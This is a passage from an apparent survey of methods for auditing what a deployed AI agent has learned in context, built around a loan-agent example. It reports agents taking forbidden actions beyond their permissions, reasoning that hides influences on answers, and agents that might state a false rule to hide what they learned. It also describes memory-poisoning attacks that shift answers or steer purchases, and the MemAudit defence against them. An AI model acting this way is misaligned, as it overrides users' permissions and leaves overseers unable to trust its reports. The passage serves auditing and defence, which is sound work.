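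Falck and colleagues compared samples from several models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with those from a Bayesian reference. With 50 observed coin tosses and 25 generated by the model, most models passed, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100 generated tosses, failures became more common. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a natural-language task about symptoms and disease.

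Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, although several earlier papers had argued that it is approximately Bayesian. Their test gives good evidence against an exact Bayesian account, but a model can also fail it by losing track of the task. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. The researchers kept most sequences short for this reason. They suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 model. All these models are old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

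Passing the test is weak evidence too. A model that always gave heads a probability of 50%, whatever it had seen, would satisfy the property exactly while learning nothing. The test also assumes that order doesn't matter, which is false if targets alternate or a bank branch changes its policy. At best, passing shows that an evaluator may treat the model as some Bayesian learner, but not which rule the model has inferred.

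### Extracting a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger positive result for agents that can pursue many different goals. If such an agent is good enough, an evaluator can learn how the agent's environment works from its choices, without access to its weights or activations.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the current state. It also assumes that the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. In this paper, a *world model* is an estimate of all these probabilities.

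The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions using a fixed, deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable. With δ = 0.1, the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed at each of these goals as the best possible agent.

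To see how the extraction works, imagine a robot that can press a button which sometimes opens a door. The door then closes again. The evaluator wants to know how likely the door is to open, and sets the robot this goal:

- Pick up a red token, then press the button 100 times and have the door open at most r times; or
- pick up a blue token, then press the button 100 times and have the door open more than r times.

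An evaluator asks a robot to predict whether a door will open more than r times in 100 attempts. The robot picks up a blue token for more than r openings or a red token for r or fewer. The evaluator watches only which token it picks up, then resets it and repeats the question with a different r. Suppose the door opens 30% of the time. A perfect agent will pick blue when r is 29 or less, because more than 29 openings are then more likely than not, and red when r is 30 or more. The evaluator can infer the 30% probability from the switch at r = 30, even though the robot never stated it.

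An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, since the two options are almost equally good near the true value. But it can't be far out without failing too often. The theorem bounds the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The button goal has depth 201, with one step for the token and two for each of the 100 presses. If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 4.8 percentage points. With 10,000 presses, the bound falls to about half a percentage point. Long goals therefore require accurate knowledge, even from an agent that often fails.

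Richens and colleagues proved, however, that nothing useful about the probabilities of outcomes can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate results. For example, to choose which of two buttons to press once, such an agent only needs to know which is more likely to open the door, not how likely each is to open it.

They also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about δ. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the method can work without meeting every condition of the theorem, at least in small environments.

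### Does the theorem cover hidden rules?

The assumption of full observability is a problem because an agent can't see a hidden rule. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables in a partly observed environment.

Counting the rule as one of the environment's laws would get round this, but the theorem would then apply only to an agent that has already learned the rule. In the guessing game, the pair 137 and 793 would be part of the transition probabilities for that series, and the agent would see everything else. If the goal is to hit the target within two guesses, a player that knows the pair always succeeds, but one that starts by halving the range succeeds 0.3% of the time. The second player has a δ of at least 0.997, so the theorem implies almost nothing about it. To verify that δ is small, the evaluator would have to know the best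 achievable performance, and hence the rule.

Richens and colleagues offer a variant that avoids this circularity. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, whether or not they are true, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. This is closer to what an auditor wants, but it assumes that the agent acts on its beliefs, which Gemini 2.5 Flash did not always do in the guessing game.

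Other assumptions also fit the loan agent badly. It can't return to the state before it submitted an application, and the branch may change its policy. The evaluator must also be able to give the agent strange goals, such as having at most 30 of the next 100 applications rejected, and the agent must try to achieve them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act at random, as language models do, as long as δ is below one half. At δ = 0.5, the agent could satisfy the requirement by choosing red or blue by coin toss every time, which would reveal nothing. With randomness, the bound for the 100 button presses rises from 4.8 to about 7.4 points.

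The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even none of it. This follows from how the goals are defined. The robot's success depends on whether the door really opens, even if the robot can't see it, so it has to know how likely the door is to open to pick the better token. It can then wander at random, because the goals have no time limit and it will eventually press the button often enough. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long could make the result false.

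If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent no longer needs information about the underlying world. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, it could perform perfectly with no information about how the states change. For the loan agent, an evaluator would naturally set goals in terms of visible results, such as accepted applications. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the hidden structure the evaluator could recover from such goals. The theorem therefore gives good reason to think that capable agents hold usable information about their environments, but it doesn't provide a method for finding an unknown rule in deployment.

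### Good predictions from a wrong model

The Richens theorem requires success on a wide range of goals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used taxi journeys to show that a model can succeed at one kind of task and still be seriously mistaken about the world.

Three transformers were trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence began with the origin and destination. One model trained on the shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest when the street lengths were slightly altered, and one on random journeys. Almost every next turn the models predicted was legal. The first model also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

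But a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

They therefore tested longer sequences, using the same logic as Moore's equivalent states. In the *compression* test, two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the model should accept the same onward routes after both. In the *distinction* test, two routes lead to different places, so the model should accept some onward route after one that it rejects after the other. A third test replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, like detours, and checked whether it could still reach the destination.

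| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Nearly shortest | 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The map implied by the routes of the model trained on random journeys contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist, yet the model coped well with detours. An incoherent world model therefore suggests that behaviour may break down in new conditions, but doesn't show when it will.

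Vafa and colleagues also tested existing language models on seating puzzles, where the models had to learn the facts from the prompt. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But it scored only 21% on a compression test, which checks whether a model allows the same further statements after two sets of statements that leave the same seatings possible. The best of the eight models scored 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the puzzles involved only three people, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The test would suit the loan agent, because an evaluator could describe the same set of applications in two ways and compare how copies of the agent continue.

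These tests don't require fine-tuning, but they use the probability a model gives each possible next token, which not every developer reveals. They also need a threshold below which a continuation counts as rejected. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends the approach with adversarial sequences, which avoid the need for a sensitive threshold.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how a model applies what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately even for unfamiliar solar systems. Then they fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. Few examples should have been enough if the transformer had learned Newton's laws, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each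 sample of solar systems. The researchers infer that it had learned separate shortcuts rather than a general law.

The *inductive bias probe* tests a model with many small invented datasets. In the simplest version, each state gets a random label of 0 or 1, and the model sees a few examples. If it has learned the proposed states, it should tend to give new inputs the same label when they belong to the same state, and often different labels when they don't. In the board game Othello, models tended to group positions by which moves were legal, even when the boards were different.

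Fine-tuning makes the orbit experiment unsuitable for auditing a deployed agent from outside. It requires control over the weights and produces a new model that may not behave like the old one. But the framework also lets an evaluator give the examples in context. With replay access, she could add small labelled sets of applications to copies of the loan agent's context and see how each copy labels the rest. She would still have to propose the states, for instance by guessing that the agent sorts applications by branch.

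### Rules that agree on every test

If two rules give the same outputs for every possible input, no behavioural test can separate them, but the difference between them doesn't matter for predicting what the agent will do. The danger is that two rules may agree on every input the evaluator tested and disagree on an input she didn't test.

Suppose an officer called Okafor handles every application at the branch that wants a second proof of address. The loan agent might have learned either of two rules:

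- Attach a second proof when the application goes to this branch.
- Attach a second proof when the application goes to Okafor.

Both rules fit all forty applications in the agent's record. The evaluator runs 300 trials on copies of the agent, varying the customers, loan sizes and branches but keeping the usual officer at each branch. In every trial, both rules correctly predict whether the agent attaches the second proof. She now has good evidence about how it will behave while the staff stay the same, but none about which rule it follows.

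In March, Okafor moves to another branch. An agent with the first rule keeps sending second proofs to the old branch, while an agent with the second rule starts sending them to the new one. The evaluator could have found this difference in advance by testing the agent on an application to the old branch with another officer's name on it, but only if she had realized that the officer might matter.

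## Asking the agent what it has learned

The evaluator could also have asked a copy of the loan agent what it had learned. If it had answered "applications that go to Okafor need a second proof of address", she would have known to test applications with different officers.

The agent's answer is a self-report, and so is the reasoning text it writes before acting. The agent may be right about itself, be mistaken, or have a reason to hide what it has learned. An evaluator without white-box access can't check these reports against the model's internals, so she has to compare them with the agent's behavior.

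### Testing a stated rule

With replay access, the comparison takes four steps:

1. Ask a copy of the agent which rule it follows.
2. Work out what that rule implies for new applications, including some on which other plausible rules would give a different result.
3. Run those applications on other copies, which have not seen the question, and count how often the predictions come true.
4. Ask an observer who has read the same record, but not the agent's answer, to predict the same results.

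The third step uses other copies because an agent's own answer could commit it to a rule. The fourth step shows whether the answer added anything to the record. Suppose the observer predicts 80% of the results correctly from the record, and 90% after reading the agent's answer. The answer has then removed half of the observer's errors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this share the *normalized simulatability gain*:

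gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain here is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the observer.

This test compares the agent's statement with its behaviour, not with the bank's real policy. An agent might wrongly believe that the branch requires a second proof only for large loans, and act on that belief. If it states the belief, it describes its own behaviour accurately, even though it is wrong about the branch. An auditor wants to hear that statement, but a study that marked answers only against the planted rule would count it as a failure.

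### Can a model state the rule it applies?

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models 64 short strings of words, each labelled true or false according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Half the strings were deliberately awkward, with misspellings or odd capitals, because ordinary ones would have fit several rules. For each model, they then picked the three rules it applied best and asked it to state them. They accepted any statement that described the model's behaviour on a wide range of strings, even if it wasn't the intended rule.

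GPT-3 labelled about 90% of new awkward strings correctly but stated the rule correctly only 7% of the time. GPT-4 stated it correctly 72% of the time. These models are now very old, but GPT-3's results show that a model can apply a rule well without being able to state it.

More recent models usually give a rule that fits their answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the model has to state the rule for the transformation and apply it to a new grid. In over 90% of cases, the stated rule matched the grid the model produced, whether or not the grid was correct.

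The statements also revealed shortcuts that were not visible in the scores. When the grids were in text form, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule. In one puzzle, where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that encoded their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Asking the agent for its rule is useful because an evaluator would be unlikely to think of one like this. People relied on wrong or unintended rules in only about 7% of their correct answers, but the comparison is rough because they saw images and the researchers could not classify 19% of their rules.

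When given images, the models were better at stating rules than at using them. o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles and the correct grid for 29%. In ICLWorld, GPT-6 Astra similarly answered questions about the rules correctly but often failed to apply them.

The match between rules and grids is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote both in the same reply and could fit one to the other. Beger and colleagues did not test whether the model would follow its stated rule on another grid. Answers also varied between runs. When they ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only about 55% of cases. Each run started from scratch, so a deployed agent that has already settled on a rule may be more consistent. An evaluator should still question several copies of the agent.

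She should also test each answer on several cases. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind, each with ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, solved 63% of the grids, but no model solved all ten grids in as many as 24% of the puzzles. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule.

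### When the statement and the behaviour disagree

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) came closer to the test described above by comparing models' stated rules with their predictions on the same new cases. Each case had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule used a few of them to decide the label. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled cases, enough to identify the rule. When asked directly to label new cases, the four models were right 67% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to those cases, accuracy fell to between 50% and 63%.

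The models mostly named too many attributes. On average, they listed about seven as relevant, nearly all of them. A loan agent that answered this way would mention the branch, the officer, the size of the loan and the customer's job, so the evaluator would learn little about which of these affect its decisions.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to see whether it could learn to state rules. These are its results on one type of rule.

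| Training | Correct predictions | Rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and making predictions | 98% | 97% |

Training on both tasks worked very well, and the skill carried over to types of rule absent from the training. But the model trained only to state rules could describe nearly every rule and still predicted no better than chance. So even if a developer trains a model to give good self-reports, an evaluator still has to check them against its behaviour. The four models in the main comparison are older than today's leading ones, so the size of the gap may have changed.

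In *Hero's Journey*, a text adventure in which agents learn from accounts of earlier quests, Zheng and colleagues scored each agent's stated rule from 0 to 2. Agents that stated the rules better tended to need fewer attempts, but the correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some agents did fairly well while saying almost nothing correct about the rule. In one task, success rose and fell with the chance that a weapon copied from the accounts would be the right one. An agent that succeeds by copying may fail to state a rule because it never learned one.

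Trusting a wrong statement can be worse than having none. *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote theories from examples and a solver used them to answer questions. One model wrote three theories about the same problem. With two of them, the solver got at least 99% of the answers right, as many as with the true theorem. The third contained a wrong formula, and with it the solver got 1% right, fewer than with no theory.

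Other statements are too vague or narrow to test properly. Contestants in the International Linguistics Olympiad work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. Its jurors marked answers from AI systems for *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) and noticed that the systems often gave an example sentence instead of a rule, and tended to miss broad patterns that people sometimes found. An evaluator who gets an answer like this has to ask a follow-up question before she can derive predictions.

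### How much explanations help an observer

Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanations help predict its answers, testing 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical case, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Another model then predicted what the first would say about a patient who differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. Across 7,000 such pairs from medicine, business and ethics, the explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%.

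No explanation could have achieved a gain of 100%, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness in the model's answers explains only part of the shortfall.

Most of the benefit did not require self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, between 88% and 95% of the gain remained. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But an evaluator could get most of the benefit by asking a different model to explain the agent's decisions.

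Some explanations were seriously misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The average gain from explanations was smallest in such dilemmas, at 6%, and largest in judgements about diabetes, at 43%.

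Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made a similar before-and-after comparison with human users as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive too. However, the models in Mayne and colleagues' own study explained single judgements based largely on what they had learned in training. The gain could be larger or smaller for a rule that an agent has picked up over forty applications.

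### Rules in the context and habits in the weights

Some well-known evidence that models can describe themselves comes from fine-tuning. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices without ever describing the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Sherburn and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they fine-tuned GPT-3 to apply ten of their rules. It learned to apply them with over 90% accuracy but could not state any of them in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still failed completely on seven of the ten.

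Neither result applies directly to the loan agent. A fine-tuned model no longer has its training examples in context, so any correct report has to come from its weights. The loan agent still has the forty applications in its context and can work out the rule from them when someone asks, even if it has never used the rule. A correct answer is therefore easier to get but weaker evidence of what the agent was doing before the question. Another model that read the same record might well give the same answer, which is why the test needs an observer.

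### Reading the reasoning

Reasoning text has an advantage over an answer to a question, because the agent writes it while working and the evaluator doesn't have to ask for it. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used reasoning text instead of explanations written for users, so it also helps predict behaviour on average.

However, a model's reasoning can leave out things that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. A hint is about the simplest thing a model can learn in context, yet the reasoning usually omitted it even when it changed the answer. So if the loan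 agent's reasoning never mentions Okafor, that is poor evidence that the officer's name makes no difference.

Both models date from early 2025. Mayne and colleagues note that such hints sway newer models less often, so researchers have fewer cases for checking whether a model reports their influence. Tests based on hints may therefore become uninformative even if models still don't mention other influences.

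Reasoning text is also becoming harder to use. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that it was less useful for overseeing the model. Some providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Even ARC Prize could not read some of Astra's reasoning when it tested the model. A summary might omit the only remark about Okafor, and the evaluator could not tell.

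### Asking how sure it is

An evaluator might also ask the agent how confident it is in its actions, and look more closely at the ones where it reports low confidence. This works only if the agent reports lower confidence when it is wrong.

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) evaluated agents' stated confidence using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct action gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On 139 hard coding problems, one widely used agent scored 0.598, and it was almost as confident in its mistakes as in its correct solutions.

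Repeating the task gave little more information. Two of the agents produced exactly the same action 94% to 96% of the time, including when it was wrong, and the agreement between their repeated attempts scored only 0.57 to 0.62. An evaluator who gets the same action from ten replays knows that the agent's behaviour is stable, but not whether it is correct.

Zhao and colleagues propose asking a *surrogate*, a separate model whose output probabilities the evaluator can read. They give the surrogate the agent's context and proposed action, ask whether the action is correct, and use its probability of answering "yes" as the confidence score. Another version uses the probability the surrogate assigns to the particular values in the action, such as the amount of a refund. The agent's developer does not have to reveal anything about the model, but the evaluator needs record access to supply the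 context.

On the hard coding problems, the surrogate scored 0.825. That test used a large surrogate, and coding may suit the method because it is easier to judge a solution than to write one. Across five other datasets, a smaller surrogate beat the agent's stated confidence by an average of only 0.022. It did no better than stated confidence on some tests with agents from other families, though the version based on particular values beat stated confidence on another set of tasks.

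Surrogate scoring is less suited to finding out what an agent has learned. It estimates whether an action is correct, and both of the loan agent's possible rules produce correct actions until Okafor moves. It may also penalise an agent for learning something unusual. Zhao and colleagues found that a surrogate's likelihood-based scores sometimes ranked a common but wrong value above the correct, unusual one. A surrogate that has not inferred the branch's rule might score a second proof of address as a mistake.

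### How far to trust the answer

The strongest reason to ask is speed. Searching blindly for a rule can take a million tests, while asking a copy of the agent takes seconds. Even an unreliable answer can be useful, because the evaluator can test any rule the agent names. If one copy in ten mentions Okafor and the other nine mention the branch, she has learned that the officer is worth varying in her tests.

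The evaluator risks testing only the details the agent mentions in its answer. If the agent follows the rule about Okafor but says it follows the rule about the branch, tests with the usual officer at each branch will appear to confirm its answer. She also has to vary details the agent leaves out, especially those that have always gone together with the ones it mentions.

An agent might give that answer because it is honestly mistaken or because it wants to hide its rule. Mayne and colleagues studied only models with no clear incentive to mislead, and leave open how far their results apply to models that have one. Such a model could report a false rule that fits its whole record, and an observer who had read that record would have no reason to doubt it. Researchers have studied models trained to hide what they know, which are a harder test for auditors.

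A denial is less useful than a false rule because it gives the evaluator no specific prediction to test. If the agent says it treats all branches alike, the evaluator can only sample more applications and look for an exception.

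## Reading the agent's transcripts and stored memory

Suppose the loan agent denies treating any branch differently. An evaluator with record access can still read its forty applications, find the first one that included a second proof of address, and see what came just before it. With replay access, she can also change those records and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### What the records contain

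Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, divide the information around an agent into four stores.

| Store | Contents | For the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Everything the model reads before its next step | Instructions, recent messages, retrieved notes, a summary of earlier work |
| Session history | The full transcript of a run, kept outside the prompt | Every application, tool call and reply |
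| Persistent memory | Notes and procedures kept between runs | "Riverside branch wants two proofs of address" |
| Environment | The files, pages and systems the agent acts on | The bank's application system |

Only the working context reaches the model. The transcript may contain a rejection letter from application 6, but by application 41 the harness may have replaced that part of the history with a one-line summary. An evaluator reading the transcript would then see a letter that is no longer in the agent's context. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which automatic summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints users set.

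The evaluator needs a copy of the context at each step, including the notes the harness retrieved. If the harness did not log those notes, she may be able to recover them by running the same search on the same memory store.

Even a perfect copy of an agent's context shows only what the agent could have used. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, gave agents notes containing a claim, such as where a user lives, and then a task that called for acting on it. In some cases the claim came from a source that had no authority to permit the action. In those cases, the agents took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time when the note left out the source and 40.5% of the time when the note named it. An evaluator who found the source in the context might wrongly assume that the agent had taken it into account.

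### Removing a note and running the agent again

To find out whether an item in the records affected the agent's behaviour, the evaluator can take four steps:

1. Restore the context and memory store from just before the behaviour, and run the agent many times without changing anything. This shows how often the behaviour recurs.
2. Remove one item, such as a note, a message or a tool result, and run the agent the same number of times.
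3. Compare the two rates, allowing for chance.
4. If the rate changes, put the item back and alter one detail at a time to find out which part matters.

Suppose the loan agent has forty notes in its memory store and always loads all of them. Note A records that the Riverside branch rejected an application with one proof of address. Note B is an instruction to send Riverside two proofs. Note C records that customers prefer email. The evaluator replays a new Riverside application 100 times with each version of the store.

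| Notes in the store | Runs with a second proof |
|---|---|
| All forty | 90 |
| All except A | 88 |
| All except B | 89 |
| All except C | 91 |
| All except A and B | 12 |
| Only A | 86 |
| Only B | 89 |
| None | 11 |

Either A or B is enough to make the agent attach the second proof, and removing both lowers the rate by 78 points. Removing only one of the three notes changes the rate by less than about 8 points, which could easily be due to chance when rates are near 90%, so testing the notes one at a time suggests that none of them matters.

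Testing every pair of notes would reveal this, but forty notes form 780 pairs, which would take 78,000 runs. Starting with an empty store and adding one note at a time needs only 4,000 and identifies both A and B. However, adding single notes misses those that work only together, such as a note that Okafor wants two proofs and another that Okafor works at Riverside. Removing either of those would stop the behaviour, so the evaluator should try both adding and removing notes.

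Deleting a note from the store can also change which other notes the agent reads. If the harness loads only the five most relevant notes, another takes the deleted one's place. Deleting from the store therefore shows what would happen if the bank deleted the note. To find out whether the note's text mattered on this occasion, an evaluator can delete it only from the saved context.

A large effect shows that the behaviour depends on the note, but it doesn't show which rule the agent took from it. To find out, the evaluator could change "Riverside" to "Hillside" in the only remaining note. If the agent then sends two proofs to Hillside and one to Riverside, it is following the branch named in the note. If it sends two proofs everywhere, it has learned a broader rule.

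### Finding the memory behind a harmful action

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automates the removal test for agents whose memory an attacker has poisoned. The attacker interacts with the agent as an ordinary user but gets it to save harmful records, which the agent later retrieves while serving other people.

The auditor can read the whole memory store, has a list of harmful events, and can replay the agent. Nobody tells the auditor which memories are poisoned or what the attacker wanted. For each harmful event, MemAudit removes each retrieved memory in turn and replays the event. The influence of memory m is

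influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output without m)

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. MemAudit adds up these scores over all the events.

MemAudit also links memories with similar meanings and uses a small language model to look for contradictions between them. A memory that contradicts its neighbours gets a higher anomaly score. MemAudit then puts the influence and anomaly scores on a common scale, weights them 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, and deletes the memories with the highest totals.

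Tan and colleagues tried this on two attacks. In a question-answering task, the poisoned memories included instructions to shift the answer to a different letter whenever a question contained the word "food". In a simulated shop, they steered customers who wanted a toothbrush to one brand's product, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought that product. Poisoned memories made up 20% of the store in the first task and 15% in the second. The table gives the attack's success rate before and after the deletions.

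| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Influence only | Anomaly only | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shop, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shop, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0.0% |
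| Shop, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random barely helped, so MemAudit must have been finding memories that mattered. But the zeros are probably optimistic. With GPT-4o on the question task, the attack still succeeded 34% of the time when influence had a weight of 0.4, and 29% at a weight of 0.8. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks they used for the main results, and an auditor of a new system would not know which weight works best. The models are also old, and the DeepSeek results are inconsistent, since a separate analysis with the same 20% of poisoned memories gives 0% instead of 10%.

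MemAudit stopped working when more of the stored memories were poisoned. With 25% poisoned, the attack on the question task succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the audit. In the shop, with 24% poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. As with notes A and B, removing one poisoned memory has little effect when others support the same behaviour. Poisoned memories that agree with one another also look less anomalous.

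The study measures how often the attack succeeds after the audit, but not how many of the deleted memories were harmless. That omission matters for an agent that has learned genuine exceptions. If most branches accept one proof of address, a correct note about Riverside may contradict similar notes and get a high anomaly score.

MemAudit also needs someone to have noticed the harm first. An evaluator could replace the harm score with a score for any other behaviour she can recognise, such as attaching a second proof, and use the influence scores to trace that behaviour to particular notes.

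### How rewriting changes a memory

A note may also misrepresent the event that produced it. Many agents periodically *consolidate* their memory, condensing long histories into short facts and rules. Zhan and colleagues tested how this affects the record of where a claim came from.

One study used 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it directly, and in the other it comes from a source that cannot authorise the agent's later action, such as an outside document or the agent's own suggestion. Seven models wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems.

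In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. For example, a third party's report that the user lives in Seattle might become "The user lives in Seattle". The only combination without this error had dropped all 350 unauthorised claims.

Averaged over all combinations, the models left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2% with their status intact, and gave 17.8% too much authority. About two-thirds of the claims that remained were misleading. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and required the models to keep it, the share with too much authority rose to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve the source, the share fell to 9.9%.

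A note that presents something as the user's wish is thus poor evidence that the user ever expressed it. The evaluator has to check the note against the transcript, which is possible only if the deployer still has the transcript. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the relevant parts of a transcript for as long as any memory based on them is kept. A missing note is also weak evidence that the agent never saw the information, since the models kept only 61.5% of the claims that users stated directly.

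Storing an explicit label with each memory helped much more than mentioning the source in the memory's text. With correct labels, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 50.3% to 5.8%, while the agents still took the action in about 54% of the cases where the user had authorised it. In a full test with automatically assigned labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and successful authorised actions went from 139 to 140. The full test used only one combination of models and instructions, so other systems may do worse.

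### Saved procedures on later tasks

Some agents save longer procedures, often called *skills*, such as how to extract a table from a PDF. By reading a skill, an evaluator can learn what the agent may do next time, but not whether the skill will help.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 skills on 382 office and software tasks from six professional roles. Giving the model a written skill raised the share of fully solved tasks by an average of 2.8 percentage points, but some results were much worse. On infrastructure tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini solved 60.0% without a skill and 48.7% with the better of two versions of the skill.

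Skills that agents revised from experience often worked best on the kind of task they were developed on. A PDF skill developed on project managers' tasks raised scores on other project-management tasks by 11.7 points, and one developed on data scientists' tasks raised scores on data-science tasks by 6.2 points. Swapping the two skills lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly needed summaries of documents, while data scientists needed to extract data from them.

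Success on the original tasks also poorly predicted success on new tasks of the same kind. EvoSkill, a system for revising skills, gained 14.9 points on the tasks it had learned from but lost 2.7 points on held-out tasks. More varied experience improved held-out results for only three of the five systems. One of these, Hermes, went from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 18.0. An evaluator who finds a skill in a memory store should therefore run the agent with and without that skill on the kind of task she cares about.

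### Records the agent cannot edit

An agent that writes its own notes can write false ones, by mistake or on purpose. Its account of what it did is more trustworthy if the harness keeps a separate log that the agent cannot change.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a system, HarnessAudit, to test whether agents stay within their permissions. It records every tool call, every use of a protected resource and every message between agents, and saves the state of the environment before and after the run. The agents never see the rules the auditor will apply. The log is *append-only* (the harness can add entries but not alter old ones), so auditors can later apply new rules to it without rerunning the agent.

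Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness on 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks but 0.34 for respecting permissions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. An evaluator who looked only at finished work would have preferred Opus and missed most of its violations. Gemini had the best overall score, 0.41 out of 1. (The paper's text gives the best as 0.32, but its component scores agree with 0.41.)

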